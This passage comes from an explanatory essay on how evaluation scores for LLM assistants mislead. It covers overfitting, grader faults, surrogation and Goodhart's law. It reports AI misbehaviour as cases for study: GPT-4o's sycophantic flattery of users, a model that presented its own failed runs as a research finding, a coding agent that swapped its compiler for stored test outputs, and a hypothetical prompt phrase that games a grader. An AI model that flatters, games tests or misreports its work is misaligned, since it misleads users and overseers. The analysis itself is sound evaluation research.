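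The new model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Within two days, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that the updated model had beaten several other candidates in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

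A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The measures recorded whether people liked the model and used it, and on average they did. OpenAI had no measure of whether the model was agreeing with people when it shouldn't.

Experiments have since shown that people can like an answer without benefiting from it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers as better and the chatbot as more trustworthy, and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

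So a company that distrusted ratings and looked at return visits instead could have reached the same wrong conclusion. But the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may reflect how much people dislike criticism. They also relied on participants' stated intention to return rather than actual return visits.

OpenAI had used thumbs data to train the update as well as to test it. It believes this new training signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. If training had taught the model to earn thumbs-up, a good thumbs score in the A/B test was poor evidence that the model had become more useful.

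The average could also have hidden a problem in one kind of conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, raises the possibility that the update made the model a better assistant for most purposes but unsuitable for personal reflection and debate. A user who wanted help with a spreadsheet might reasonably have preferred the updated model.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good, and to giving more weight to its testers' impressions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August, according to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term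 usefulness. It still counted return visits as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful.

The targeted tests seem to have worked. According to OpenAI figures reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, the rate of sycophantic replies was 14.5% for GPT-4o and under 6% for its successor, GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. But some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

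A company can fit a product to such a goal without training on it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that releasing an update only if more users come back optimises for return visits, whatever the update was meant to do. The shop's developers already optimise for the pass rate this way, since they keep a revision only when the score rises. If they chose prompts by satisfaction rate instead, they could end up with an assistant that pleases customers with charming apologies and promises of refunds they never receive.

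## What it means when pass rates rise and satisfaction stays flat

The shop's pass rate rose by 22 points over 40 revisions, while its satisfaction rate stayed at about 80%. It is tempting to conclude that the developers overfitted their 100 cases. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The pass rate rose from 70% to 92%.
2. If the assistant's real quality had risen as much, satisfaction would have risen by enough for the survey to detect.
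3. Satisfaction did not rise.
4. So most of the increase in the pass rate was not real quality.
5. So the developers overfitted the cases.

The survey could have detected the improvement only if enough customers answered it. Suppose the shop has 500 ratings from before the revisions and 500 from after, with the same satisfaction rate in both. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. If each point of true pass rate adds 0.35 points of satisfaction, as assumed earlier, a real gain of 22 points would have raised satisfaction by 7.7, so the shop can rule that out. It can't rule out a real gain of 14 points, which would have added only 4.9. To conclude that most of the increase wasn't real, the shop has to rule out any real gain above 11 points, which would take about 830 ratings from each period. It also has to assume that nothing else, such as a run of late parcels, lowered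 satisfaction at the same time.

Even if the shop has enough ratings and customers really did gain very little, the developers may not have overfitted the cases. Four shops with different problems could all report a 22-point rise and flat satisfaction. The table shows how many points each shop's pass rate would rise when measured in four ways. Fresh cases come from the same months of conversations as the original 100. Current traffic means cases written from this month's conversations. Careful human grading means that experts, instead of the usual language model, judge the replies to those current cases.

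| The shop's problem | Reused cases | Fresh cases | Current traffic | Careful human grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers overfitted the cases | 22 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Customers' questions changed | 22 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| The grader rewards the wrong thing | 22 | 22 | 22 | 3 |
| Customers don't value the improvement | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

In the last shop, experts agree that the replies are much better, but only in ways customers don't care about, such as quoting the exact clause of the returns policy. A manager who sees only the pass rate on the reused cases and the satisfaction rate can't tell which of these shops they run.

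Rising satisfaction doesn't rule out overfitting either. A more generous refund policy would please customers even if the developers had overfit their cases with rules about kettle lids.

### Where the 22 points went

A real team is likely to have several of these problems at once. Suppose the shop takes all four measurements and finds gains of 22, 8, 5 and 3 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the first version has a 70% pass rate in all four.

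| Measurement | First version | Latest version | Gain | Points lost | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused cases | 70% | 92% | 22 | | |
| Fresh cases | 70% | 78% | 8 | 14 | Adaptive overfitting |
| Current traffic | 70% | 75% | 5 | 3 | Changed traffic |
| Careful human grading | 70% | 73% | 3 | 2 | A grader that rewards the wrong thing |

Only the 14-point drop from reused to fresh cases is adaptive overfitting, which includes both lucky scores and memorised cases. The 8-point gain on fresh cases is slightly below the 9 to 14 points that prompt optimisers' results suggest, which is plausible for developers who made 40 revisions and read every failure.

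Customer satisfaction is measured in different units from good replies. A 3-point gain in good replies would raise satisfaction by about 1 point, from 79.5% to 80.6%, and the shop would still report "about 80%".

If the developers had made the same real improvements without overfitting, their pass rate would have risen by 8 points instead of 22. The score would have been accurate, and customers would be as satisfied as they are now. To help customers more, the developers would have needed to write better revisions, which a more accurate score might have helped them choose.

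The size of each loss depends somewhat on the order of the measurements. Suppose the grader is lenient mainly about questions that have only recently become common. Experts who regraded the replies to old conversations would find little wrong with its grades, and the shop would blame the traffic alone for a loss that the grader's leniency helped cause. The shop should change one thing at a time and report the order of the changes.

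### Testing for overfitting

To measure the overfitting, the shop needs new cases that differ from the old ones only in having played no part in development. It could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the archive that supplied the original cases, covering the same months and leaving out any that the developers have read.
2. Ask somebody who has not worked on the prompt to write the pass criteria, following the original instructions.
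3. Run both the first and the latest version on these cases, with the same model, tools and grader.

If each case takes 15 minutes to write, writing them all takes about 25 hours. Running the assistant takes very little work by comparison.

Using last week's conversations would be easier, but it would mix overfitting with changes in what customers ask. The gain would fall from 22 points to 5, and the developers would blame overfitting for all 17 lost points, even though 3 came from those changes.

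A hundred cases give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the latest version passes 78 of them, its true pass rate is probably between 70% and 86%. The estimated adaptivity gap is 92 minus 78, or 14 points, with a margin of about 8 points either way, so it could be from 6 to 22. That is enough to show that the developers overfitted the cases. If the latest version had passed 85, the gap would have been 7 points with a margin of 7, and the shop could hardly have told whether there was any overfitting.

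The same 100 cases are less informative about whether the latest version is better than the first. Suppose it fixes 16 of the first version's failures and breaks 8 cases that used to pass. The net gain is 8 points, but the margin of error is between 9 and 10 points, so the real gain could be zero. The shop would need about 1,000 fresh cases to reduce the margin to 3 points. Writing them would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each.

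### Testing for changed traffic

A real improvement can matter less over time if customers ask fewer of the questions it helps with. Suppose the latest prompt is better only at handling simple returns, which made up 40% of the old conversations, and raises their pass rate by 20 points. The overall gain on fresh cases is then $0.4\times 20=8$ points. The shop later adds a web page where customers can arrange simple returns themselves, and these returns fall to 25% of conversations. The gain on current traffic is now $0.25\times 20=5$ points, although the assistant handles each return as well as before.

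People who build recommender systems, which choose products or films to show a user, treat changing traffic and misleading tests as separate problems. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) lists "temporal drift" as a data problem and the "offline-online gap" as an evaluation problem.

The direct test is to write cases from this month's conversations, run both versions on them with the usual grader, and compare the gain with the gain on fresh cases from the old months. But with as much churn as in the example above, the shop would need about 4,100 cases from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the two gains. With 100 from each, the margin of error on that difference would be about 13 points.

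Counting topics is much cheaper. A language model can sort thousands of old and new conversations by topic, and a person can check a sample of the labels. If $w_k$ is the current share of topic $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the gain on that topic, the expected gain on current traffic is

$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k.$$

The shop would know each topic's share accurately, but its estimates of the gains would be rough. The 20-point gain on returns comes from only 40 of the 100 fresh cases, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way. The calculation also misses changes within a topic. If customers now ask about returns mainly when the web page has rejected them, the questions have become harder even though they are still labeled as returns.

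### Testing the grader

The best evidence that a grader can be too generous comes from programming, where the usual grader is a set of automated tests. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares such tests with human review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed all the human author's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects.

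Three of the four submissions that passed had no fault in their main function. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work. The tests didn't cover everything that a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, would require. Overfitting to the tests can't explain these results, because the agent never saw the tests.

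Four submissions are too few to show that passing code is never good enough to merge. If half of all such code were good enough, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. In METR's follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

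To make that adjustment, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%. The models' pass rates on the automated tests were 24 points higher than their adjusted approval rates. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. The shop's experts will be inconsistent too, so the shop should mix in some replies it already knows are good and see how many the experts approve.

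METR compared two verdicts on the same code for the same problems, so the 24-point gap comes from the grader, not from reuse of the cases. METR notes that the gap doesn't necessarily mean the agents were incapable of better work, because each had only one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer.

But the shop's puzzle is about a gain, and a strict grader and a lenient one can measure the same gain. If the maintainers had always scored models 24 points below the tests, both would have recorded the same progress. METR's evidence for a difference in progress is weaker than its evidence for a gap in scores. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. In one of the three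 projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

A little algebra shows when a faulty grader exaggerates a gain. Let $q$ be the share of replies that are really good, $a$ the chance that the grader passes a good reply, and $b$ the chance that it passes a bad one. The pass rate is

$$p=aq+b(1-q).$$

If the grader keeps making the same mistakes, so that $a$ and $b$ stay constant, a quality increase of $\Delta q$ raises the pass rate by $(a-b)\,\Delta q$, which is less than the real gain. The measured gain exceeds the real gain only if the grader's mistakes change in the assistant's favour.

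Repeated revision can cause that. The shop's developers may have found that the grader passes any confident statement about what happens next, even a wrong one, and gradually written a prompt that produces such statements. Suppose the grader always passes 95% of good replies. A real rise from 70% to 73% would then be measured as a rise from 70% to 75% if the grader passed about 12% of the first version's bad replies and 21% of the latest version's. The grader would pass bad replies at the same rates on fresh cases, so this loss would not appear in the adaptivity gap.

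Developers can test the grader by having experts grade both versions' replies to the same current cases, without knowing which version wrote each reply, and comparing the experts' verdicts with the grader's. Because both judge the same replies, chance differences between two sets of cases don't affect the comparison. If the grader and the experts disagree as often as in the example, 400 cases would measure the 2-point loss with a margin of 4 points, and 1,600 cases with a margin of 2. At five minutes a reply, the experts would need 67 hours for 400 cases and 267 hours for 1,600. The smaller study would detect only a large fault in the grader, but reading the replies on which the verdicts differ might show the developers what the fault is.

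### Testing whether users value the improvement

Users can be indifferent to an answer that experts agree is good. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied this with MyScholarQA, a "deep research" system that searches scientific papers and writes a report with citations. The system infers a profile of a user's interests from papers the user has chosen, then suggests ways to adapt each report to that profile.

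Balepur and colleagues first tested MyScholarQA on invented researchers, with language models as judges. Given a researcher's profile, the judges preferred suggestions tailored to it over generic ones in more than 90% of comparisons. But when five real users tried an early version, they liked about 60% of each kind. Five people are too few to measure a small difference, and the judges had compared the suggestions by how well they fitted the profile. Still, the result is a good example of an improvement that raises a grader's scores but may not matter to users.

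In the main study, 21 computer scientists used the system in 90-minute interviews and gave 1,044 judgments on its profiles, suggestions and reports. They were satisfied 73% of the time. The rest of their judgments revealed nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed, such as suggestions that were too narrow and reports that were too vague. Some other complaints would be hard to find without asking the user, such as that a statement in their profile was accurate but unimportant to them.

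Balepur and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict these reactions. For each output that a user disliked, they selected two that the same user liked, one at random and one in a similar style. They gave four models the same context the user had, along with six worked examples and a definition of the fault, and asked them to predict whether the user would be satisfied. Always answering "yes" would be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the models did significantly better than this majority-class baseline.

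This is a serious failure for a judge meant to replace users, but the judges' answers may still have contained some information. Suppose a judge correctly flags 40% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flags 20% of the liked ones. It is right two-thirds of the time, the same as the baseline, but it is twice as likely to flag a disliked output as a liked one, so a developer comparing two versions could still learn something from it. Preferences about a personal research report are also probably harder to predict than a customer's reaction to a missing refund.

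Users may also see no benefit from a real improvement until the work is good enough to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the requirements that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, limited the length of answers in an experiment so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The same model shared first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

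Newer versions also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index. A model can meet most requirements and still complete hardly any tasks perfectly. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each with 65% probability would complete about 1% of tasks perfectly, and one that met each with 90% probability would complete about 35%. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

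Epoch's comparison can't show how much of the difference between benchmark scores and useful work is overfitting. Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the difference: benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Only the last of these resembles overfitting. The gaps in SpecBench similarly came from both memorisation and poor integration.

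The shop can check its own criteria more directly by having experts grade 300 conversations that customers have rated, then comparing the satisfaction rates for replies graded good and bad. At five minutes each, the grading would take 25 hours. If the earlier assumptions are right, the rates will be 90% and 55%, a difference of 35 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If there is little or no difference, the criteria are probably about things customers don't notice.

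A large difference would be harder to interpret, because easy questions tend to produce both good replies and happy customers. The shop needs an A/B test to find out whether better replies cause higher satisfaction. Detecting a 3-point gain would take about 23,000 ratings for each version.

A prompt change can be worthwhile even if a large A/B test finds no effect on satisfaction. Suppose the latest prompt stops the assistant from promising refunds that the shop's rules don't allow. Experts would mark this as a clear improvement, but customers who had hoped for a refund would leave lower ratings, which could cancel out any gains elsewhere. The opposite happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update, which users preferred even though it was worse for some of them. To see whether the stricter prompt helped, the shop would have to look at what happened after the conversation, such as how many customers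 came back to complain about a refund that never arrived.

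## In what sense this is Goodhart's law

People often explain results like the shop's by citing Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Suppose a government notices that inflation tends to follow growth in bank deposits. If it then limits that growth to keep prices down, people may move their money into other forms, and deposit growth will stop predicting inflation.

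The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published it in 1997 in a paper on the auditing of British universities, drawing on a chapter by Keith Hoskin. In one of her examples, the more a university expects its students to get an upper-second-class degree, the harder it is to tell students apart by that grade.

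The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar idea, arguably before Goodhart. In 1976 he wrote that achievement tests can be good indicators of what pupils have learned, as long as teachers aim at general competence. When the scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and also distort the teaching.

Goodhart claims that a relationship between two quantities breaks when somebody relies on it for control. Strathern claims that the measure becomes less useful, and Campbell also claims that the activity itself gets worse. At the shop, Goodhart and Strathern would expect the pass rate to become a poor guide to the assistant's quality. Campbell would also expect the development work to suffer, for example if the developers spend their time on the last eight failing cases while thousands of customers have other problems.

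### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. If the shop's customers start asking different questions, the old cases become a worse guide to current service, but this isn't a Goodhart effect by that definition because it would have happened even if nobody had tried to raise the pass rate.

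Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high value of an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. The shop's developers do this when they keep a revision that scored well partly by luck. The effect is unavoidable, because an inexact measure always diverges from the goal among the highest scores.

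Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose the developers checked their grader on replies with apologies of one or two sentences, and within this range the replies with longer apologies were better. Over many revisions, the apologies grow to a full paragraph. The grader still passes these replies, but customers have to search for the answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a similar example about the length of answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and report that language models they optimised against an automated judge wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

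The grader's mistake could have two causes. The relationship may have been curved all along but looked straight over the range the developers checked. Or it may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads low above the speed it was built for. In either case the developers are extrapolating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this makes the extremal variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, since the behaviour can change sharply.

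In causal Goodhart, somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The simplest form is "metric manipulation". Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the pupils anything. The shop's rule about cracked kettle lids comes close to metric manipulation, because it turns one failure into a pass but helps only about one customer in a thousand. A line of code that returns the right status for a single order number is a pure case.

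This variant requires an intervention, whereas the regressional and extremal ones need only selection. If the developers had written 40 prompts in advance and picked the best, they could have mistaken luck for quality, but they could not have revised a prompt to fix a particular case.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent whose goal differs from that of the person who set the measure. In the usual example, a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant also put Campbell's law in this category, because Campbell was writing about people who corrupt a statistic for their own ends.

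The shop could run into this variant if it gave its prompt to an optimiser whose only objective was the pass rate. The optimiser might try a prompt that makes the assistant end every reply with "Your problem is now fully resolved", and keep it because the grader passes more replies.

It is debatable whether such a program counts as an adversary, since it only keeps whatever scores best. In a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about the four variants, Manheim argues that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, the optimiser's trick is an extremal or causal failure that occurs because the optimiser's goal differs from the shop's. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 models to be capable of adversarial strategies. A more recent candidate for an adversary is the coding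 agent that replaced its working C compiler with a table of stored test outputs.

### How much of a high score is real

The regressional variant is easy to calculate. Suppose the shop has many versions of its prompt, whose true pass rates $G$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_G^2$. Each version's score is $M=G+\xi$, where the error $\xi$ is independent of $G$ and normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. We want the expected true pass rate of a version that scored $m$.

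Take the quantity $G-\lambda M$ and choose $\lambda$ so that it is uncorrelated with the score:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(G-\lambda M,\,M)=\sigma_G^2-\lambda\,(\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}.$$

Since $G$ and $M$ are jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes $G-\lambda M$ and $M$ independent. Learning the score therefore doesn't change the expected value of $G-\lambda M$, which is $\mu-\lambda\mu$. Adding $\lambda m$ back gives

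$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\mu+\lambda\,(m-\mu).$$

The expected true gain is the gain in score multiplied by $\lambda$, the share of score variance that comes from real differences in quality. Gao and colleagues prove the same formula and show that it also holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a narrow range.

Suppose the average version passes 70% of fresh cases and true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, a variance of 9. The luck in a score on 100 cases has a variance of about 21, the square of the 4.6-point standard error. Then $\lambda=9/30=0.3$. If a version scores 80, which is 10 points above average, the developers should expect 3 of those points to be real, for a true rate of 73%. With 400 cases, the variance of the luck would fall to 5.25 and $\lambda$ would rise to 0.63, so the same score would imply a true rate of about 76%.

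*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat because you can "just use Bayes!" If the developers know roughly how much their versions differ, they can shrink each score towards the average and report the result.

But the formula assumes that the error is independent of quality and follows a normal distribution. It doesn't apply to the shop's 92%, because the developers wrote rules for the cases they had seen fail. The errors those rules introduce all favour the new version, and their size depends on how narrow the rules are.

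### Whether overfitting is only a sampling error

A statistician might object that none of this is Goodhart's law, because nothing is wrong with the measure. The pass rate on a random sample of cases is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate on all of them. If the developers reuse the sample until the estimate is wrong, they have made a statistical mistake, which they can fix by drawing a new sample.

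*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues against treating the regressional variant as Goodhart's law. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but height is an imperfect guide, so the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player. That was equally true before anyone picked a team by height, so the measure has not become worse and no regularity has collapsed. Counting this as Goodhart's law would extend the law to every imperfect measurement.

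This objection is reasonable for versions written in advance. The measure does get worse in a technical sense. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero among the options with the very highest scores. With normally distributed errors, however, it falls extremely slowly, and the post mentions this kind of effect but sets it aside as beside the point.

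The objection is weaker once developers write each revision in response to earlier results. Before the first revision, a score on 100 cases would fall within about 9 points of the true pass rate 95% of the time. The developers relied on this observed statistical regularity when they used the score to guide their revisions. In the worked example where the shop measured its losses, the final score was 14 points higher than the pass rate on fresh cases. The regularity had broken down because the developers used it this way, as Goodhart described. Gao and colleagues likewise call overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the real objective includes doing well on other samples.

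So overfitting can be both a statistical mistake and a Goodhart effect. But the objection still reveals a practical difference, because fresh cases solve only some of the shop's problems.

| Variant | What happens at the shop | Do fresh cases reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The developers keep a revision that scored well by luck | Yes |
| Extremal | Apologies grow beyond the length at which the developers checked the grader | No |
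| Causal | The developers add a rule for one cracked kettle lid | Yes |
| Adversarial | An optimiser finds a closing sentence that the grader rewards | No |

Fresh cases use the same grader, so they can't expose a weakness in it. The adversarial row depends on what the optimiser exploits. If the optimiser had memorised the right answers to the 100 cases instead of finding a weakness in the grader, fresh cases would expose this immediately.

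In the worked example, the objection holds for the 14 points that disappeared on fresh cases, but not for the 2 points that disappeared only when experts replaced the grader, because those 2 points came from an error in the measure, not in the sample.

### Why satisfaction might stay flat instead of falling

The shop can be an example of Goodhart's law even though its customers are no less satisfied than before. Both Goodhart's wording and Strathern's mean only that the measure will stop being a reliable guide to the goal, not that the goal will get worse. Under a stronger version of the law, if people optimise a proxy effectively enough, the goal will end up worse than if they had done nothing. Typically the proxy and the goal improve together at first, then the goal levels off while the proxy keeps rising, and with still more optimisation the goal declines.

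El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a similar line. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Using the model $M=G+\xi$, they ask what happens to the goal $G$ as you accept only higher and higher scores. The answer depends on how common very large errors are:

- If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves for a while and then stays level. This is the weak version.
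- If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors. Among them, a higher score goes with a worse result, which is the strong version.

With normally distributed errors, the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure weakens among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this outcome "benign" in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

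When errors are heavy-tailed, selecting too strictly can backfire even with a very good proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, being more selective than taking the top 14% can be counterproductive. Picking the best of 40 means taking the top 2.5%, which by the same rule would need a correlation of about 0.9997.

The luck in a pass rate isn't heavy-tailed, so the shop has no reason to expect harm from it. A grader's faults could be closer to heavy-tailed. Most revisions might hardly affect how often the grader makes a mistake, while one unusual phrase might lead it to pass nearly every bad reply. An optimiser that tries thousands of prompts is much more likely to find that phrase than a developer who tries 40.

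Harm can also arise without heavy tails if the error depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the two to be correlated. If their covariance is $c$, the expected true gain per point of score is

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2+c}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2+2c}.$$

With $c=0$ this is the same $\lambda$ as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider the case where quality varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. But suppose the variance of quality is 9, the variance of the error is 25 and the covariance is −12. The fraction is then −0.3, so each extra point of score goes with 0.3 points less quality. This would happen at the shop if the revisions that most impressed the grader tended to serve customers worst, for example by promising refunds the shop will not pay.

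These results describe scores that can rise without limit, but a pass rate stops at 100%, so they are only a rough guide for the shop. The effect on the shop's service depends on whether the changes that raise the score do damage elsewhere. A rule about one kettle lid barely helps or harms other customers, so a prompt full of such rules would leave service about the same unless the rules had harmful side effects on other requests. Ordinary memorisation therefore gives little reason to expect satisfaction to fall.

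Both a rise and a fall appeared in Gao and colleagues' main experiment. They used a large "gold" model in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. They then had a language model write many answers to each request, up to 60,000, and kept the answer that the proxy scored highest. The more answers they chose from, the higher the proxy's score, but the gold model's score rose and then fell. It followed the formula

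$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues suggest that the regressional variant reduces $\alpha$, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's. They attribute the decline, and so most of $\beta$, to the extremal variant, because the selected answers become unlike those on which the proxy was trained. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and proxies with more training data also held up better.

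In this formula, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. A team that measured quality only at the start and the end could therefore find no change, even though the system had improved considerably and then lost the improvement. The shop is in a similar position because it compared satisfaction before the first revision with satisfaction after the last.

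Flat satisfaction is also compatible with a small real improvement, as in the worked example, so the shop can't tell from the 80% figure which version of the law applies. The strong version does occur in practice. About one in ten of the automated hyperparameter searches described earlier ended with a worse setting than it started with, and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o pleased users while making the model worse for some of them.

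### Treating the pass rate as the goal

A team can produce all of these effects without trying to game the test. One reason is surrogation, a term from accounting research for the tendency to treat a measure of a goal as the goal itself. A manager who is supposed to make customers happier may come to see the survey score as customer happiness, and stop asking whether the two could differ.

In two experiments reported in *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several, presumably because it is harder to mistake any one of several measures for the goal. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found that managers who had helped to select the strategy were less likely to confuse it with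 its measures. Taking part in the discussion without making the choice did not seem to have the same effect.

Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but a later study, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it, even when nobody's pay depended on the measure. The study also supports the theory that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. A brain-imaging experiment by Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, fits this theory. It found that greater brain activity and longer response times went with less surrogation. This is only an association, so telling people to think harder might not help.

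These experiments were about business strategy, so developers may behave differently. Developers often know that their evaluation set is a rough proxy because they wrote it. But they see the pass rate after every change and may hear from customers only occasionally, and these conditions favor surrogation.

At the shop, it could happen like this. One developer reads the conversation about the kettle and adds a rule because that customer should have been offered a new lid. Another rewords the greeting, sees the pass rate rise from 84% to 86%, and keeps the new wording, as the team always does. A third deletes an instruction about unusual orders because the score is a point higher without it. The manager congratulates them when they pass 90%. By then their meetings are about the cases that still fail, and nobody has asked for some time whether those cases are typical of what customers need.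 Each decision is reasonable given what the developers can see, and nobody means to mislead anyone.

Overfitting can happen without surrogation, because revisions that don't improve the assistant can still raise the score by luck, even when the developers remember that the score is a proxy. Surrogation does more damage afterwards, because a team that believes the assistant's quality is 92% sees no reason to spend 25 hours writing fresh cases to check the score.

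## Keeping an evaluation set informative

If the shop's developers start revising the prompt against fresh cases, they will overfit those too. To keep a score trustworthy for longer, a team can hide some cases from its developers, limit what the developers learn from each run of those cases, or replace the cases regularly.

### Held-out sets

A held-out set is a group of cases that the team keeps out of development and uses only to check the result. If no revision depends on the held-out results, neither lucky scores nor memorised cases can inflate the held-out pass rate. For tuning a language-model grader, *AI Evals* recommends putting 10% to 20% of the labelled examples in the prompt, using 40% to 45% for development and saving the rest for one final test.

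Dividing the cases at random isn't always enough. If a customer wrote to the shop three times about one lost parcel, those conversations could end up on both sides of the split, and a rule about that parcel would then raise both scores. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI-written clinical notes, recommends splitting "at the unit that shares structure, not at the row". The study split by consultation, because test items from the same consultation shared a transcript and a list of facts. For the shop, the unit would be a customer or an incident, such as one faulty batch of kettles.

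The shop could go further and put each topic entirely on one side of the split, as Lumer and colleagues did with their news questions, but that is a harder test than the shop needs. Future customers will ask about returns just as past ones did, so a held-out set with no familiar topics would underestimate how much a good rule about returns helps them.

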